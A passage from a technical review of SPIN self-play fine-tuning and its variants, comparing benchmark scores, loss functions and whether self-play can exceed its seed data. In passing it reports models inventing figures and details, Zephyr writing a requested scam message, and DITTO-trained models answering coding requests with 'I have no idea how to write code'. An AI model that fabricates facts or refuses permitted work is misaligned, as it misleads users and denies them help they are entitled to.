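The size of the gain is less certain. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li and colleagues ran two rounds of SPIN on a model of the same name and gained 1.5 points on average, whereas Chen and colleagues had gained 4.0. Part of the difference arises because the two teams measured TruthfulQA differently. But on GSM8K, the score rose from 31.9 to 35.6 in the re-run and from 26.8 to 35.8 in the original, so much of the original gain in arithmetic may reflect a low starting score. In notes on their code, Chen and colleagues warn that Hugging Face has since changed the starting model, and that different versions of the test software give different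 scores. On a much smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, Li and colleagues found that two rounds of SPIN did not change the average score.

### SPIN against DPO

SPIN was slightly behind DPO after one round and 1.9 points ahead after four. About half of that lead comes from GSM8K, and the two were level on TruthfulQA.

The two methods learned from different kinds of answers, though. For the DPO pairs in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), four other models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. None of these answers came from the model in training, so the pairs contained no examples of its own mistakes, which SPIN's pairs always include.

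A developer with a judge could have this advantage too, by using the judge to compare the model's latest answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test that, so SPIN's lead may show only that training a model on its own recent answers helps. SPIN also trained for longer. Counting repeats, it used about 700,000 pairs over four rounds, while the Zephyr model that Tunstall and colleagues released was trained on fewer than 200,000.

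Chen and colleagues also leave it unclear which DPO model they compared SPIN with. They name zephyr-7b-beta, the released Zephyr, in their text but zephyr-7b-dpo-full in their table, where the scores differ from those that Tunstall and colleagues report. Both teams used ARC, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and MMLU. On these four tests, the final SPIN model averages 66.6, and the DPO model in Chen and colleagues' table averages 65.5. The released Zephyr averages 66.4 according to Tunstall and colleagues. The 0.2-point gap between SPIN and the released Zephyr could easily come from a difference in test software.

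### The missing MT-Bench score

MT-Bench is closer to ordinary use than any of these tests. The model answers open questions in eight areas, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. SPIN raised the score from 5.94 to 6.46 in the first round, 6.65 in the second and 6.78 in the third. Chen and colleagues give no score for the fourth. They write that SPIN's results are comparable to DPO's on both MT-Bench and the leaderboard. Their tables contain no MT-Bench score for a DPO model, but Tunstall and colleagues report several scores that allow a rough check.

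| Model | Reported by | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model that SPIN started from | Chen and colleagues | 5.94 |
| The same model after three rounds of SPIN | Chen and colleagues | 6.78 |
| Mistral-7B after one epoch of SFT on UltraChat | Tunstall and colleagues | 6.64 |
| The same, plus one epoch of DPO | Tunstall and colleagues | 7.00 |
| Released Zephyr (three epochs of DPO) | Tunstall and colleagues | 7.34 |
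| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Tunstall and colleagues | 7.94 |

SPIN's best MT-Bench score is 0.56 below the released Zephyr's and only 0.14 above what Tunstall and colleagues got from SFT alone. On this evidence, the claim that SPIN matches DPO on MT-Bench is wrong, or at least unsupported.

SPIN started from a lower score than DPO but gained more. It added 0.84 points, while DPO added 0.36 in one epoch and 0.70 in the released model. But the two SFT models they started from are 0.70 points apart, even though both were Mistral-7B trained on UltraChat and should have been nearly the same. Something else must have differed, perhaps the checkpoint or the prompt format. If such a mismatch lowered SPIN's starting score, part of its gain may have come from correcting the mismatch. Running both methods from one checkpoint with one prompt format would test this and take little compute.

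### Who wrote the reference answers

No person wrote the answers in Chen and colleagues' data, or even most of the questions, although they call it human-annotated. The data comes from UltraChat, which Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. They built it by having two copies of OpenAI's ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant.

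The opening questions also came largely from ChatGPT. For one part of the dataset, it generated 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It then wrote ten questions on every subtopic and ten more based on each of these questions. For another part, it wrote instructions for about 100,000 passages of web text, such as requests to summarise or translate them. The full dataset has about 1.5 million dialogues.

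Two human annotators scored each dialogue in a sample of 500, and the answers averaged 0.96 for helpfulness, 0.99 for honesty and 1.00 for harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1. But the annotators could skip dialogues that needed expert knowledge or were hard to verify, so the check provides little evidence about errors on difficult subjects. This matters because SPIN always treats the reference answer as the better one, even when it is wrong.

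Tunstall and colleagues cut the dataset to the 200,000 dialogues that SPIN later drew on, after noticing that a model trained on all of it picked up ChatGPT's mannerisms. The model would begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Their filters removed many such answers, but evidently not every disclaimer.

One of the prompts that Chen and colleagues show asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The reference answer opens with a disclaimer about lacking the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds of SPIN, the model opened with a similar disclaimer, but then cited a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC, with growth forecasts of 2.3% a year for Horsham and 2.8% for the region, which it had probably made up. It had learned to open like the reference answer but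 not to hold back from giving figures. SPIN can also correct mistakes. The SFT model claimed that two addresses in Bonn were the same place, although the prompt made clear that they weren't, and the model got this right from the second round on.

The experiment was therefore a case of distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a stronger one. Tunstall and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the ChatGPT model behind UltraChat, scores 7.94 on MT-Bench. SPIN's starting model scored 2.0 points lower, and three rounds closed about two fifths of the gap. This is useful for copying a stronger model, but a laboratory that already has the strongest model can't use SPIN this way. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes SPIN as a way to recover the level of the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues themselves note that a fixed target limits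 performance.

Preference labels also influenced the reference answers. Tunstall and colleagues list GPT-3.5-Turbo among the models that had been through RLHF, so the preferences of OpenAI's labellers had already shaped the answers that SPIN imitated. SPIN needed no new labels here because it could rely on the effects of old ones. The experiment doesn't show how well SPIN would have worked with reference answers from a model without RLHF, or from ordinary people writing quickly.

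The rival method, DPO, did not use human labels either. GPT-4 judged the answer pairs used for DPO and also graded MT-Bench. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong. The comparison was between training on one AI model's answers and training on another's judgements, and no person compared the results.

### What the tests leave out

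Five of the six leaderboard tests are multiple choice. The test software measures the probability the model assigns to each option, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A model could therefore improve on all five and still write rude or long-winded answers, or ignore part of a user's instructions. Tunstall and colleagues ran several of the same tests on Zephyr, mainly to check that training hadn't damaged its reasoning or truthfulness. They point out that the leaderboard doesn't directly measure how well a model converses.

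TruthfulQA is the benchmark closest to what developers use preference labels for, and SPIN's gain on it was large. But a model that gives true options more probability in a multiple-choice test may still invent facts when it writes freely, as the Horsham answer suggests.

The tests don't cover how the model handles harmful requests, and SPIN's seed data give little reason to expect that it improved at this. Ding and colleagues designed UltraChat to cover ordinary questions, writing tasks and help with texts, and the harmlessness score of 1.00 suggests that the sampled dialogues contained almost nothing dangerous. Zephyr's preference pairs had the same weakness. GPT-4 rated answers for qualities like honesty and helpfulness, and Tunstall and colleagues left safety for later work. When they asked Zephyr to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that it was for educational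 purposes. Neither SPIN nor its DPO rival had any training aimed at reliability in situations that the data don't cover, which is the third sense of "beyond the seed data".

### What preference labels added after SPIN

Chen and colleagues also trained the final SPIN model further with DPO, on the same pairs that GPT-4 had judged. They report that the average rose from 63.16 to 64.05, but the six scores they list for this model average 64.74, so that row contains a mistake. The mistake is most likely in the WinoGrande score, which jumps by 4.3 points after barely moving before. Lowering it by 4.1 points would produce the reported average.

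Apart from WinoGrande, almost all of the gain is on TruthfulQA, where the score rose by 5.2 points to 60.1. Neither SPIN nor DPO alone had scored above 55.2. The preference data must have contained something that the model hadn't learned from the reference answers in four rounds of SPIN.

That something could have been the new prompts and answers rather than GPT-4's judgements of them. An experiment by Tunstall and colleagues suggests it was the judgements. They gave their SFT model another epoch of SFT on only the top-rated answers from the preference data, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19. When they used DPO instead, which also learns from the rejected answers, the score rose to 7.00. So training on good answers alone wasn't enough. But neither team tried SPIN with the top-rated answers as references, which would have shown whether the model learned anything from the rejected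 answers that it couldn't have learned from its own answers.

### Do good answers already contain people's preferences?

In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) use a simple example to explain why a model needs wrong answers as well as right ones. If someone asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, the right and wrong answers can be identical until the last few characters, so SFT on the right one also makes most of the wrong one more probable. To make the wrong ending less probable, training has to penalize it directly. Their method does this with answers that the starting model writes itself, sometimes under instructions meant to produce bad ones. Unlike SPIN, it doesn't need new answers from the updated model. They report results comparable to or better than those of SFT followed by preference training. If that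 holds, much of the benefit of preference training may come from training against bad answers, regardless of where those answers come from.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can learn human preferences without seeing rejected answers. They took only the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used them as reference answers. After training, they measured the probability the model assigned to both answers in unseen pairs. The SFT model gave the rejected answers more probability than the preferred ones. Models trained with two methods that contrast the reference answers with the model's own answers did the opposite. One of these methods includes SPIN as a special case.

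This is probably the best evidence that SPIN-type training can recover some of what preference labels contain. However, people had already chosen the reference answers as the better ones in their pairs, so the method still relied on human labels. In a larger test on the same data, Li and colleagues used a reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring preferred answers. Training a second reward model on those answers, and then a language model on its rewards, did better than SFT. But the first reward model also graded the results, and the test didn't include SPIN.

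Li and colleagues' method, which collects new answers from the model more often than SPIN does, performed about as well as SPIN on UltraChat. With the same total amount of training as two rounds of SPIN, its best version averaged 61.03 on the leaderboard tests, and SPIN averaged 61.02. Versions that collected answers even more often did slightly worse.

### Learning one person's style from seven examples

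SPIN did much worse when it had only a few reference answers. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model to write like a particular person. They trained a separate version of Mistral-7B for each of 20 authors, using seven texts by that author. Ten of the authors wrote emails and blog posts, and ten wrote news articles. GPT-4 then compared pairs of outputs from different methods and chose the one that sounded more like the author's real writing. The table shows how often each method won.

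| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Prompt with all seven examples | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

SPIN did worse than SFT on the same data, a comparison it had won on UltraChat. The difference is within the margin of error for emails and blog posts, but it is nearly 12 points for news articles.

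DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues' own method, resembles SPIN in outline. It starts with a little SFT, has the model write answers, and trains it with DPO to prefer the author's texts to its own. It differs from SPIN in two main ways. DITTO also uses answers from all earlier versions of the model, and it counts an answer from a later version as better than one from an earlier version. Its reference model, the one in the denominators of the loss, stays fixed, whereas SPIN replaces it every round.

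Shaikh and colleagues changed parts of DITTO one at a time and tested each change on the emails and blog posts. Dropping the comparisons between versions lowered its win rate only from 70.1% to 68.1%, and dropping the comparisons with older answers lowered it to 63.6%. Updating the reference model as SPIN does lowered it to 45.8%. They suspect that the updates lead to overfitting, meaning that the model fits its few examples too closely to write well about anything else. That seems plausible, because SPIN's penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point. Memorising is much harder with 50,000 reference answers. SPIN wasn't designed for seven examples, so this result limits where the method is useful but doesn't cast doubt on the UltraChat scores.

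DITTO also sometimes made models lose general skills. A common reply to programming requests was "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the added training for such requests solved the problem.

Shaikh and colleagues then ran a user study. Sixteen participants each wrote or edited four emails as examples, and later chose between new emails from different methods without knowing which was which. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participants had written and refined 46.9%. The user study did not include SPIN.

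In a last experiment, Shaikh and colleagues compared examples with preference labels for one person, an author of the paper, who supplied four example texts for DITTO and labelled 500 pairs of answers for DPO. When the answers came from the original Mistral model, even 500 labels brought DPO no closer to DITTO. When they came from a model that had already had SFT on the four texts, the labels helped, but DPO would still have needed more than 500 to catch up. The evidence is weak, since it comes from one person and only 20 pairs of outputs per comparison, but the explanation is convincing. If neither answer in a pair sounds like the person, choosing the better one gives the model much less information about how that person writes than a single real email would.

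## Why do the gains fade, and do newer versions fix this?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model's average score rose in all four rounds of SPIN. Teams that repeated the experiment found smaller gains, which soon levelled off or reversed. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds of SPIN as a baseline for SPACE, their own variant. They used 50,000 prompts and reference answers from UltraChat200k and tested two starting models, Mistral-7B and the Zephyr SFT model that Chen and colleagues had used. The averages below cover the six original tests and four others, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count.

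| SPIN, re-run | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Mistral-7B, average | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| From Mistral-7B, GSM8K only | 37.68 | 38.29 | 32.85 | 40.26 | 34.87 | 34.70 |
| From the SFT model, average | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| From the SFT model, GSM8K only | 25.85 | 29.34 | 31.08 | 36.62 | 33.59 | 31.69 |

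SPIN gained 3.4 points when starting from the SFT model, then lost 1.0 point. It never gained a full point when starting from Mistral-7B, so it had little gain to lose. That second run is a hard test, though, because Mistral-7B had not had any SFT, and SPIN is meant for models that more SFT no longer improves.

Single runs are also noisy. When Wang and colleagues reran SPIN from Mistral-7B as a baseline for a second variant, T-SPIN, the second-round model scored 39.7 on GSM8K instead of 32.9. The best round may therefore be largely a matter of luck. Both papers show a third-round peak when training starts from the SFT model, but this is probably one result reported twice, because the third-round scores are identical on all eight tests the papers share, while the scores for the other rounds mostly differ.

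Two other studies also suggest that later rounds of SPIN add little and sometimes do harm. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) trained the Zephyr SFT model on 20,000 examples. Its average score rose from 58.7 to 59.6 in the first round, then fell to 59.0 and 58.6 in the next two. In *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.8 in the first round and was 64.9 after the fourth.

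### Do the two answers become too similar?

Wang and colleagues blame success: as the model improves, its answers come to resemble the references. When it writes exactly the reference answer, the two log-ratios in SPIN's loss cancel, and the loss on the pair is $\log 2$ whatever the parameters are. If every pair were like this, every possible model would minimise the loss, and training could wander anywhere. (The SPACE paper prints SPIN's loss as a difference of two losses. Chen and colleagues use the loss of a difference, as does the T-SPIN paper, and that is the version meant here.)

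Identical pairs do occur. One UltraChat prompt asks which song the singer Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather, and after three rounds of SPACE the model's one-sentence answer matched the reference word for word. But a model can match the *distribution* of the references without matching each answer. Take the earlier example with two possible answers, and suppose that the references and the model both give the first one 80% of the time. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, they are identical in 68% of pairs. In 16% the reference is the first answer and the model's is the second, and in another 16% it is the other way round. If training now moves the log-odds by $z$, with $\lambda=1$, the expected loss is

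$$0.68\,\log 2+0.16\,\big[\ell(z)+\ell(-z)\big]$$

The loss is 0.693 at $z=0$ and 0.732 at $z=1$ or $z=-1$. The identical pairs don't affect which $z$ is best, but the other pairs give the loss a single minimum at $z=0$, where the model is unchanged. The objective is therefore still meaningful when the model reaches its target.

Near the target, the useful signal becomes weak. Moving the log-odds by 0.1 raises the expected loss by only 0.0004. But each pair of different answers still pushes the model towards whichever one happened to be the reference, and with one reference per prompt these pushes may not cancel out. That could make the scores drift, but only if the model is close to the references.

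The evidence suggests that SPIN's gains fade before the model's answers match the references. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score both, and in each round about 30% of the model's answers scored at least as high as the reference. If the two sets came from the same distribution, the figure would be at least 50%. They also found that the model's answers hardly changed after the first round and remained far from the references in log-probability.

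Their own explanation is that a large difference in log-probability makes the loss small, which leaves the model little to learn from. This can't be right at the start of a round, when SPIN's loss is $\log 2$ on every pair, however different the answers are. It could well be right soon afterwards, because very different answers are easy to separate. Li and colleagues recorded a collapse in SPIN's gradient, which fits this explanation much better than the idea that the answers have become too similar.

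The 30% figure points to another problem. SPIN may often push the model away from an answer as good as the reference. Xie (2026), in *FormulaSPIN*, gives an example from spreadsheets. `SUM(A1:A5)` and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` give the same result, but SPIN penalises whichever one the model wrote if the reference used the other. The two formulas can swap roles in the next example, so the training signals conflict. Xie runs the formulas to see which are equivalent, and gives a correct alternative at most a quarter of the weight of a wrong answer. Xie also drops identical pairs, whose gradient is zero anyway. Few tasks outside programming and mathematics allow such an easy check.

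### Both answers can become less probable

SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, and the gap can grow while both answers lose probability. Suppose a round of training lowers the reference answer from 10% to 5% and the model's old answer from 20% to 1%. With $\lambda=1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.10, even though the model is now half as likely to write the reference answer. The 24 percentage points of probability that the pair lost have gone to other answers, some of which may be worse than either. The next round can partly correct this, because the model will then write some of those answers and training will lower their probability.

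Wang and colleagues observed the problem in SPIN's first round, where the gap widened only because the reference answers lost probability more slowly than the model's own. Li, Zhou and colleagues confirmed the decline in the fourth round, on both UltraChat and GSM8K problems, but their average benchmark scores for SPIN held steady. Falling reference probabilities evidently don't have to lower benchmark scores, at least not within four rounds.

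SPIN rewards only the change in an answer's probability, so an answer can have a high reward and still be unlikely. The T-SPIN paper reports that in the second round of SPIN, the reference answer had a higher reward but a lower log-probability than the model's own answer in nearly half of the training examples. In the second and third rounds, the reference answers were on average less probable than the model's own.

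### Playing against older models

Chen and colleagues' code reuses answers from the previous round. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, an early (2024) attempt to remedy the fading gains, tested whether this reuse matters, using the small model Gemma-2b.

When the rejected answers came from the two latest models, the average score rose from 46.65 in the first round to 47.19 in the second and 47.60 in the third. When they came from the latest model only, it stayed flat, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. The two set-ups are the same in the first round, when there is only one earlier model, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points. By the third round the difference was 3.1 points, so the older answers probably helped.

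This may explain part of the disagreement over SPIN. Li, Zhou and colleagues followed the official code and saw a plateau. The T-SPIN paper describes 50,000 newly generated answers per round and mentions no older ones, and its SPIN scores peaked and then declined. If its baseline left out the older answers, the comparison is a little unfair to SPIN as Chen and colleagues ran it.

Both set-ups on Gemma-2b also included the paper's main proposal, α-SPIN, which ties the model to its starting point. The reference model in the denominators becomes a mixture of the previous model and the original one:

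$$p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,p_0(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

This is equivalent to splitting the drift penalty between the two models. With $\alpha=1$ the method is ordinary SPIN, and with $\alpha=0$ the reference model never changes, as in DPO. Values below 0.8 held the model so close to its starting point that it barely improved, so the reported results use 0.95. On MT-Bench, α-SPIN appeared to do better than SPIN on humanities and science questions, but the paper has no leaderboard scores for plain SPIN for comparison.

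Because of the tie, even ideal training with α-SPIN no longer matches the references exactly. In the two-answer example, with $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=0.95$, it settles at 77.9% for the first answer instead of the references' 80%. This small error is acceptable if the tie prevents large swings.

### SPACE: judging each answer separately

SPACE is based on noise contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that learns a distribution by telling real samples from artificial ones. SPIN compares the answers in a pair with each other. SPACE instead classifies each answer on its own as a reference or a generated one. Write $r(y)=\log\,(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_t(y\mid x))$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the last round. With equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the loss is

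$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(r(y))+\ell(-r(y'))\big]$$

The first term of SPACE's loss falls when the reference answer becomes more probable, and the second falls when the model's old answer becomes less probable. Suppose the reference answer has lost 2 units of log-probability and the old answer has lost 8. The gap between these changes is 6, so SPIN's loss with $\lambda=1$ is 0.002 and training on this pair is practically finished. SPACE's loss is 2.13, up from 1.39 at the start, and nearly all the remaining gradient raises the reference answer's probability. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the rewards of the reference answers rose in the first round of SPACE and hovered around zero in later rounds.

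SPACE directly addresses falling probabilities, but it does less about identical pairs than the paper suggests. When $y=y'$, the loss is $\ell(r)+\ell(-r)$, which is lowest at $r=0$. The pair therefore keeps the answer's probability where it is, which may prevent drift but teaches the model nothing new. At the start of a round, SPACE's gradient is the same as SPIN's with $\lambda=1$ on every pair, and the two methods differ only once the probabilities have begun to move.

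Wang and colleagues prove that SPACE's loss is lowest when the model equals $p_{\text{data}}$, and that further training leaves such a model unchanged. To see why, suppose we mix reference and generated answers. The probability that a given answer is a reference is $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_t)$, and the model's estimate is $p_\theta/(p_\theta+p_t)$. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average KL divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, which is zero only if $p_\theta=p_{\text{data}}$.

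This is a sound guarantee, but ideal SPIN with $\lambda=1$ also reaches $p_{\text{data}}$ in one round and stays there. The theorems don't explain why SPACE would be more stable. (The paper's proof that the model stays at the target also replaces "the same distribution" with "the same answer", the confusion behind its account of SPIN's instability. The result is still true, because it follows from the first theorem.)

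SPACE did clearly better in the experiments. Starting from Mistral-7B, its average score rose in every round, from 48.42 to 50.18, 51.48, 51.83, 52.03 and 52.43. GSM8K rose from 37.7 to 46.0, TruthfulQA from 42.6 to 51.9 and IFEval from 23.6 to 35.9, and these three tests account for about three quarters of the gain. Starting from the Zephyr SFT model, SPACE reached 49.00, only 0.75 above SPIN's best round. SPACE's lead may be larger on Mistral-7B because that model had not been through SFT, and SPACE's first term raises the probability of the reference answers much as SFT does.

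Wang and colleagues also compared SPACE with SFT, starting both from Mistral-7B. Two rounds of SPACE on 50,000 reference answers beat SFT on 100,000 and on all 200,000, and running SFT twice over every example added little. So SPACE seems to get more out of each reference answer than SFT does.

The method needs a lot of computing. On eight H100 GPUs, each round took 0.83 hours to generate answers and 3.2 hours to train, so five rounds come to about 160 GPU-hours. Generating three answers per prompt instead of one raised the first-round average by about a point, but the advantage had disappeared by the third round. It also nearly tripled the time. The paper gives no computing time for SFT, so it shows a saving in data but not necessarily in money.

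### T-SPIN: adding the original model's answers

T-SPIN makes two changes to SPIN. It removes the reference model, and it adds a third answer to each pair, $y_0$, which the original model wrote before any self-play:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y)-\alpha\log p_\theta(y')\big)+\beta\,\ell\big(\alpha\log p_\theta(y')-\alpha\log p_\theta(y_0)\big)\big]$$

All the probabilities are conditional on the prompt $x$. The first term favours the reference answer over the latest model's answer, and the second favours the latest answer over the original one. If $y$ and $y'$ become identical, the second term still gives the model something to learn. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, with $\beta=0$ in the first round and 0.1 afterwards. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in α-SPIN.)

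The reference model drops out of T-SPIN's objective because T-SPIN rewards the opponent for entropy, that is, for spreading probability over many answers, whereas SPIN penalises the opponent for moving away from its previous version. The best opponent then has probabilities proportional to $\exp(c(y)/\alpha)$, where $c$ is the main player's score. Choosing $c=\alpha\log p_\theta$ makes the new model its own best opponent, as in SPIN, and training works directly on the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

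However, this also removes the guarantee that the model will stay at its target. If $p_t=p_{\text{data}}$, neither answer in the first term is more likely to be the reference, so the best score is the same for every answer. The score is $\alpha\log p_\theta$, so it can be constant only if all answers are equally probable. In the two-answer example, a model that started at 50% and reached 80% would fall back to about 54% after an ideal round of T-SPIN with the paper's settings. SPIN and SPACE would leave it at 80%. Real training may not reach the minimum of T-SPIN's loss, but that minimum can't explain any stability T-SPIN shows in practice.

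The measured results were nevertheless stable. The table compares each new method with the SPIN run reported in that method's paper. The averages in the two papers cover different tests, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| New method | Starting model | Start | SPIN, best round | SPIN, round 5 | New method, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 | 48.57 | 52.43 |
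| SPACE | Zephyr SFT model | 44.88 | 48.25 | 47.26 | 49.00 |
| T-SPIN | Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.32 | 45.02 |
| T-SPIN | Zephyr SFT model | 38.56 | 41.14 | 40.62 | 43.47 |

Starting from the SFT model, T-SPIN's average score rose in every round. Without the original model's answers, the average dipped in the second round and ended at 41.79 instead of 43.47. Putting the reference model back also lowered the average in every round. Including the original model's answers and removing the reference model therefore both seem to help.

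Two tests account for 4.3 of the 4.9 points that T-SPIN gained over the SFT model. GSM8K rose from 25.9 to 40.7, and IFEval from 2.8 to 31.1. The SFT model's IFEval score is suspiciously low, because the model is Mistral-7B with extra training on following instructions, and plain Mistral-7B scored 23.6. Perhaps the test didn't use the prompt format that the SFT model was trained on, in which case much of the gain may come from adapting to a different format.

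In the same paper, SPIN didn't outperform further SFT on the same data until the third round, although that advantage had been the best-supported claim for SPIN. Starting from the Zephyr SFT model, two passes of further SFT on the 50,000 reference answers gave an average of 40.65, compared with 39.84 for two rounds of SPIN and 42.56 for two rounds of T-SPIN. SFT on all 200,000 answers reached 42.01, above every round of SPIN but below T-SPIN's second.

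### Tests by other groups, and the fixed target

SPACE and T-SPIN come from largely the same authors, who used the same data, the same two starting models and eight of the same ten tests. All the scores above for both methods are the authors' own. This makes the agreement between them weaker evidence than two independent successes would be. The papers don't compare the methods directly. On the eight shared tests, T-SPIN's final model trained from Zephyr SFT averages 1.8 points higher than SPACE's, but nearly all of the difference comes from IFEval.

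Li, Zhou and colleagues provide some outside support for the idea behind SPACE, though not for SPACE itself. Their method, TPAW, gives a reference answer six times its usual weight whenever the answer's probability has fallen, and trains against answers from the three latest models. With TPAW, the rewards of the reference answers rose instead of falling. After four rounds of training starting from Llama-3.1-8B, TPAW averaged 65.8 and SPIN averaged 64.9. Preventing the decline seems to add about a point, although TPAW changes several things at once.

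None of these variants replaces the reference answers. *IRIS* (2026) describes existing improvements to self-play as different ways of minimising an f-divergence, one of a family of distances between distributions that includes KL. On that view, they differ in how they measure and reduce the distance to the references. Li, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the SFT data limits what TPAW can achieve.

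Yang and colleagues let the target change. GPT-4o-mini scores both answers, and the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred answer, even if the model wrote it. They also add trainable noise to keep the gradients from fading. The Zephyr SFT model's average score rose from 58.7 to 61.2, while SPIN stalled. But this method brings back preference labels, which now come from GPT-4o-mini and reflect its preferences. In one of their examples of an improved answer, the prompt includes an advertisement for a bottle of wine in a wooden box and asks for a description of the box. The SPIN model replied that it didn't have the details. Their model described a felt-lined box with a hinged lid, about 14 by 9 by 4 inches, though the advertisement included none of these details.

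## Can self-play exceed the data it starts from?

SPIN has exceeded its seed data in the weakest of the three senses, because it has often, though not always, beaten further SFT on the same reference answers. Writing better answers than the references is much harder, and there is a short argument that SPIN can't do it.

### The ceiling argument

1. SPIN aims at the distribution of the reference answers, and ideal training stops once the model matches it.
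2. The answers that the model writes along the way contain no new evidence about what people want, because they come from the model itself.
3. So whatever the finished model knows about people's wishes came from the reference answers or was already in the starting model.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the starting data limits how good the model can become. They suggest that a target that changes during training might let a model exceed that limit, perhaps even reaching a superhuman level.

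The first step follows from their theorems. In practice, training can fall short of the target or overshoot it, but the method is not designed to exceed it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, make the second step precise. They use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $X$ be what the model is meant to learn, and $P_t$ its parameters after $t$ rounds. Suppose that the model generates its own training data and that no other signal about $X$ enters the loop. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

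$$I(P_{t+1};X)\le I(P_t;X)$$

Self-play may help a model find patterns it had missed in its starting data, but it won't supply information about human preferences that the data doesn't contain.

SPIN uses the reference answers $D$ in every round, so its loop isn't closed in this way. But the answers are the same each time, and every later model depends only on $P_0$, $D$ and random sampling. The same inequality therefore gives $I(P_t;X)\le I(P_0,D;X)$ for any number of rounds, which makes the third step hard to fault as a claim about information.

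### Using knowledge more reliably

Still, a model can get much better at using what it already knows. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of its attempts. The majority answer from 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. If developers then train the model to give the majority answer directly, its accuracy on that question rises from 60% to nearly 100% without any outside information about the question. If the model is right in only 40% of attempts, the majority answer is right about 2% of the time, and training on it makes the model answer wrongly almost every time.

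A model can become more accurate than its references without learning anything new if their mistakes are spread across different wrong answers and it gives their most common answer. SPIN is built to match its references instead, so at its ideal stopping point, a model whose references are wrong 20% of the time is also wrong 20% of the time.

A model could also beat its references on a measure that nobody trained it for, by combining their style with skills from pretraining. SPIN's largest gain was in arithmetic, which is consistent with this. But the UltraChat experiments don't show a model overtaking its source. On MT-Bench, SPIN scored well below the ChatGPT model that wrote the references.

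Preference labels can avoid this ceiling because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from human preferences, without a demonstration. Yang and colleagues argue in their survey that even this advantage may disappear once models are about as capable as the people judging them.

### When checking is easier than answering

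To improve on its references, a model needs some way of telling its better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well models can do this unaided. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers by a true standard that the model never sees. The model writes many answers, grades them, and keeps the ones it grades highly. If $f[w]$ is the distribution of the answers it keeps, the generation-verification gap is

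$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f[w])-J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and, when grading its own answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 24 points over its original accuracy. Training on the kept answers should raise its accuracy to about 64%. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and the training would not improve its accuracy.

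Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question. On school mathematics, the medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading, and the smallest had almost none. On trivia, the gap was under one point for every size of Qwen-2, although the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a fact has no basis for recognising it.

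On small Sudoku puzzles, the three smaller Qwen-2 models had a negligible gap, even though checking a Sudoku is much easier than solving one. The largest model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but 25.8% of the solutions it kept were right. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap probably appears at a different size in newer models, but the explanation for the trivia result doesn't depend on model size.

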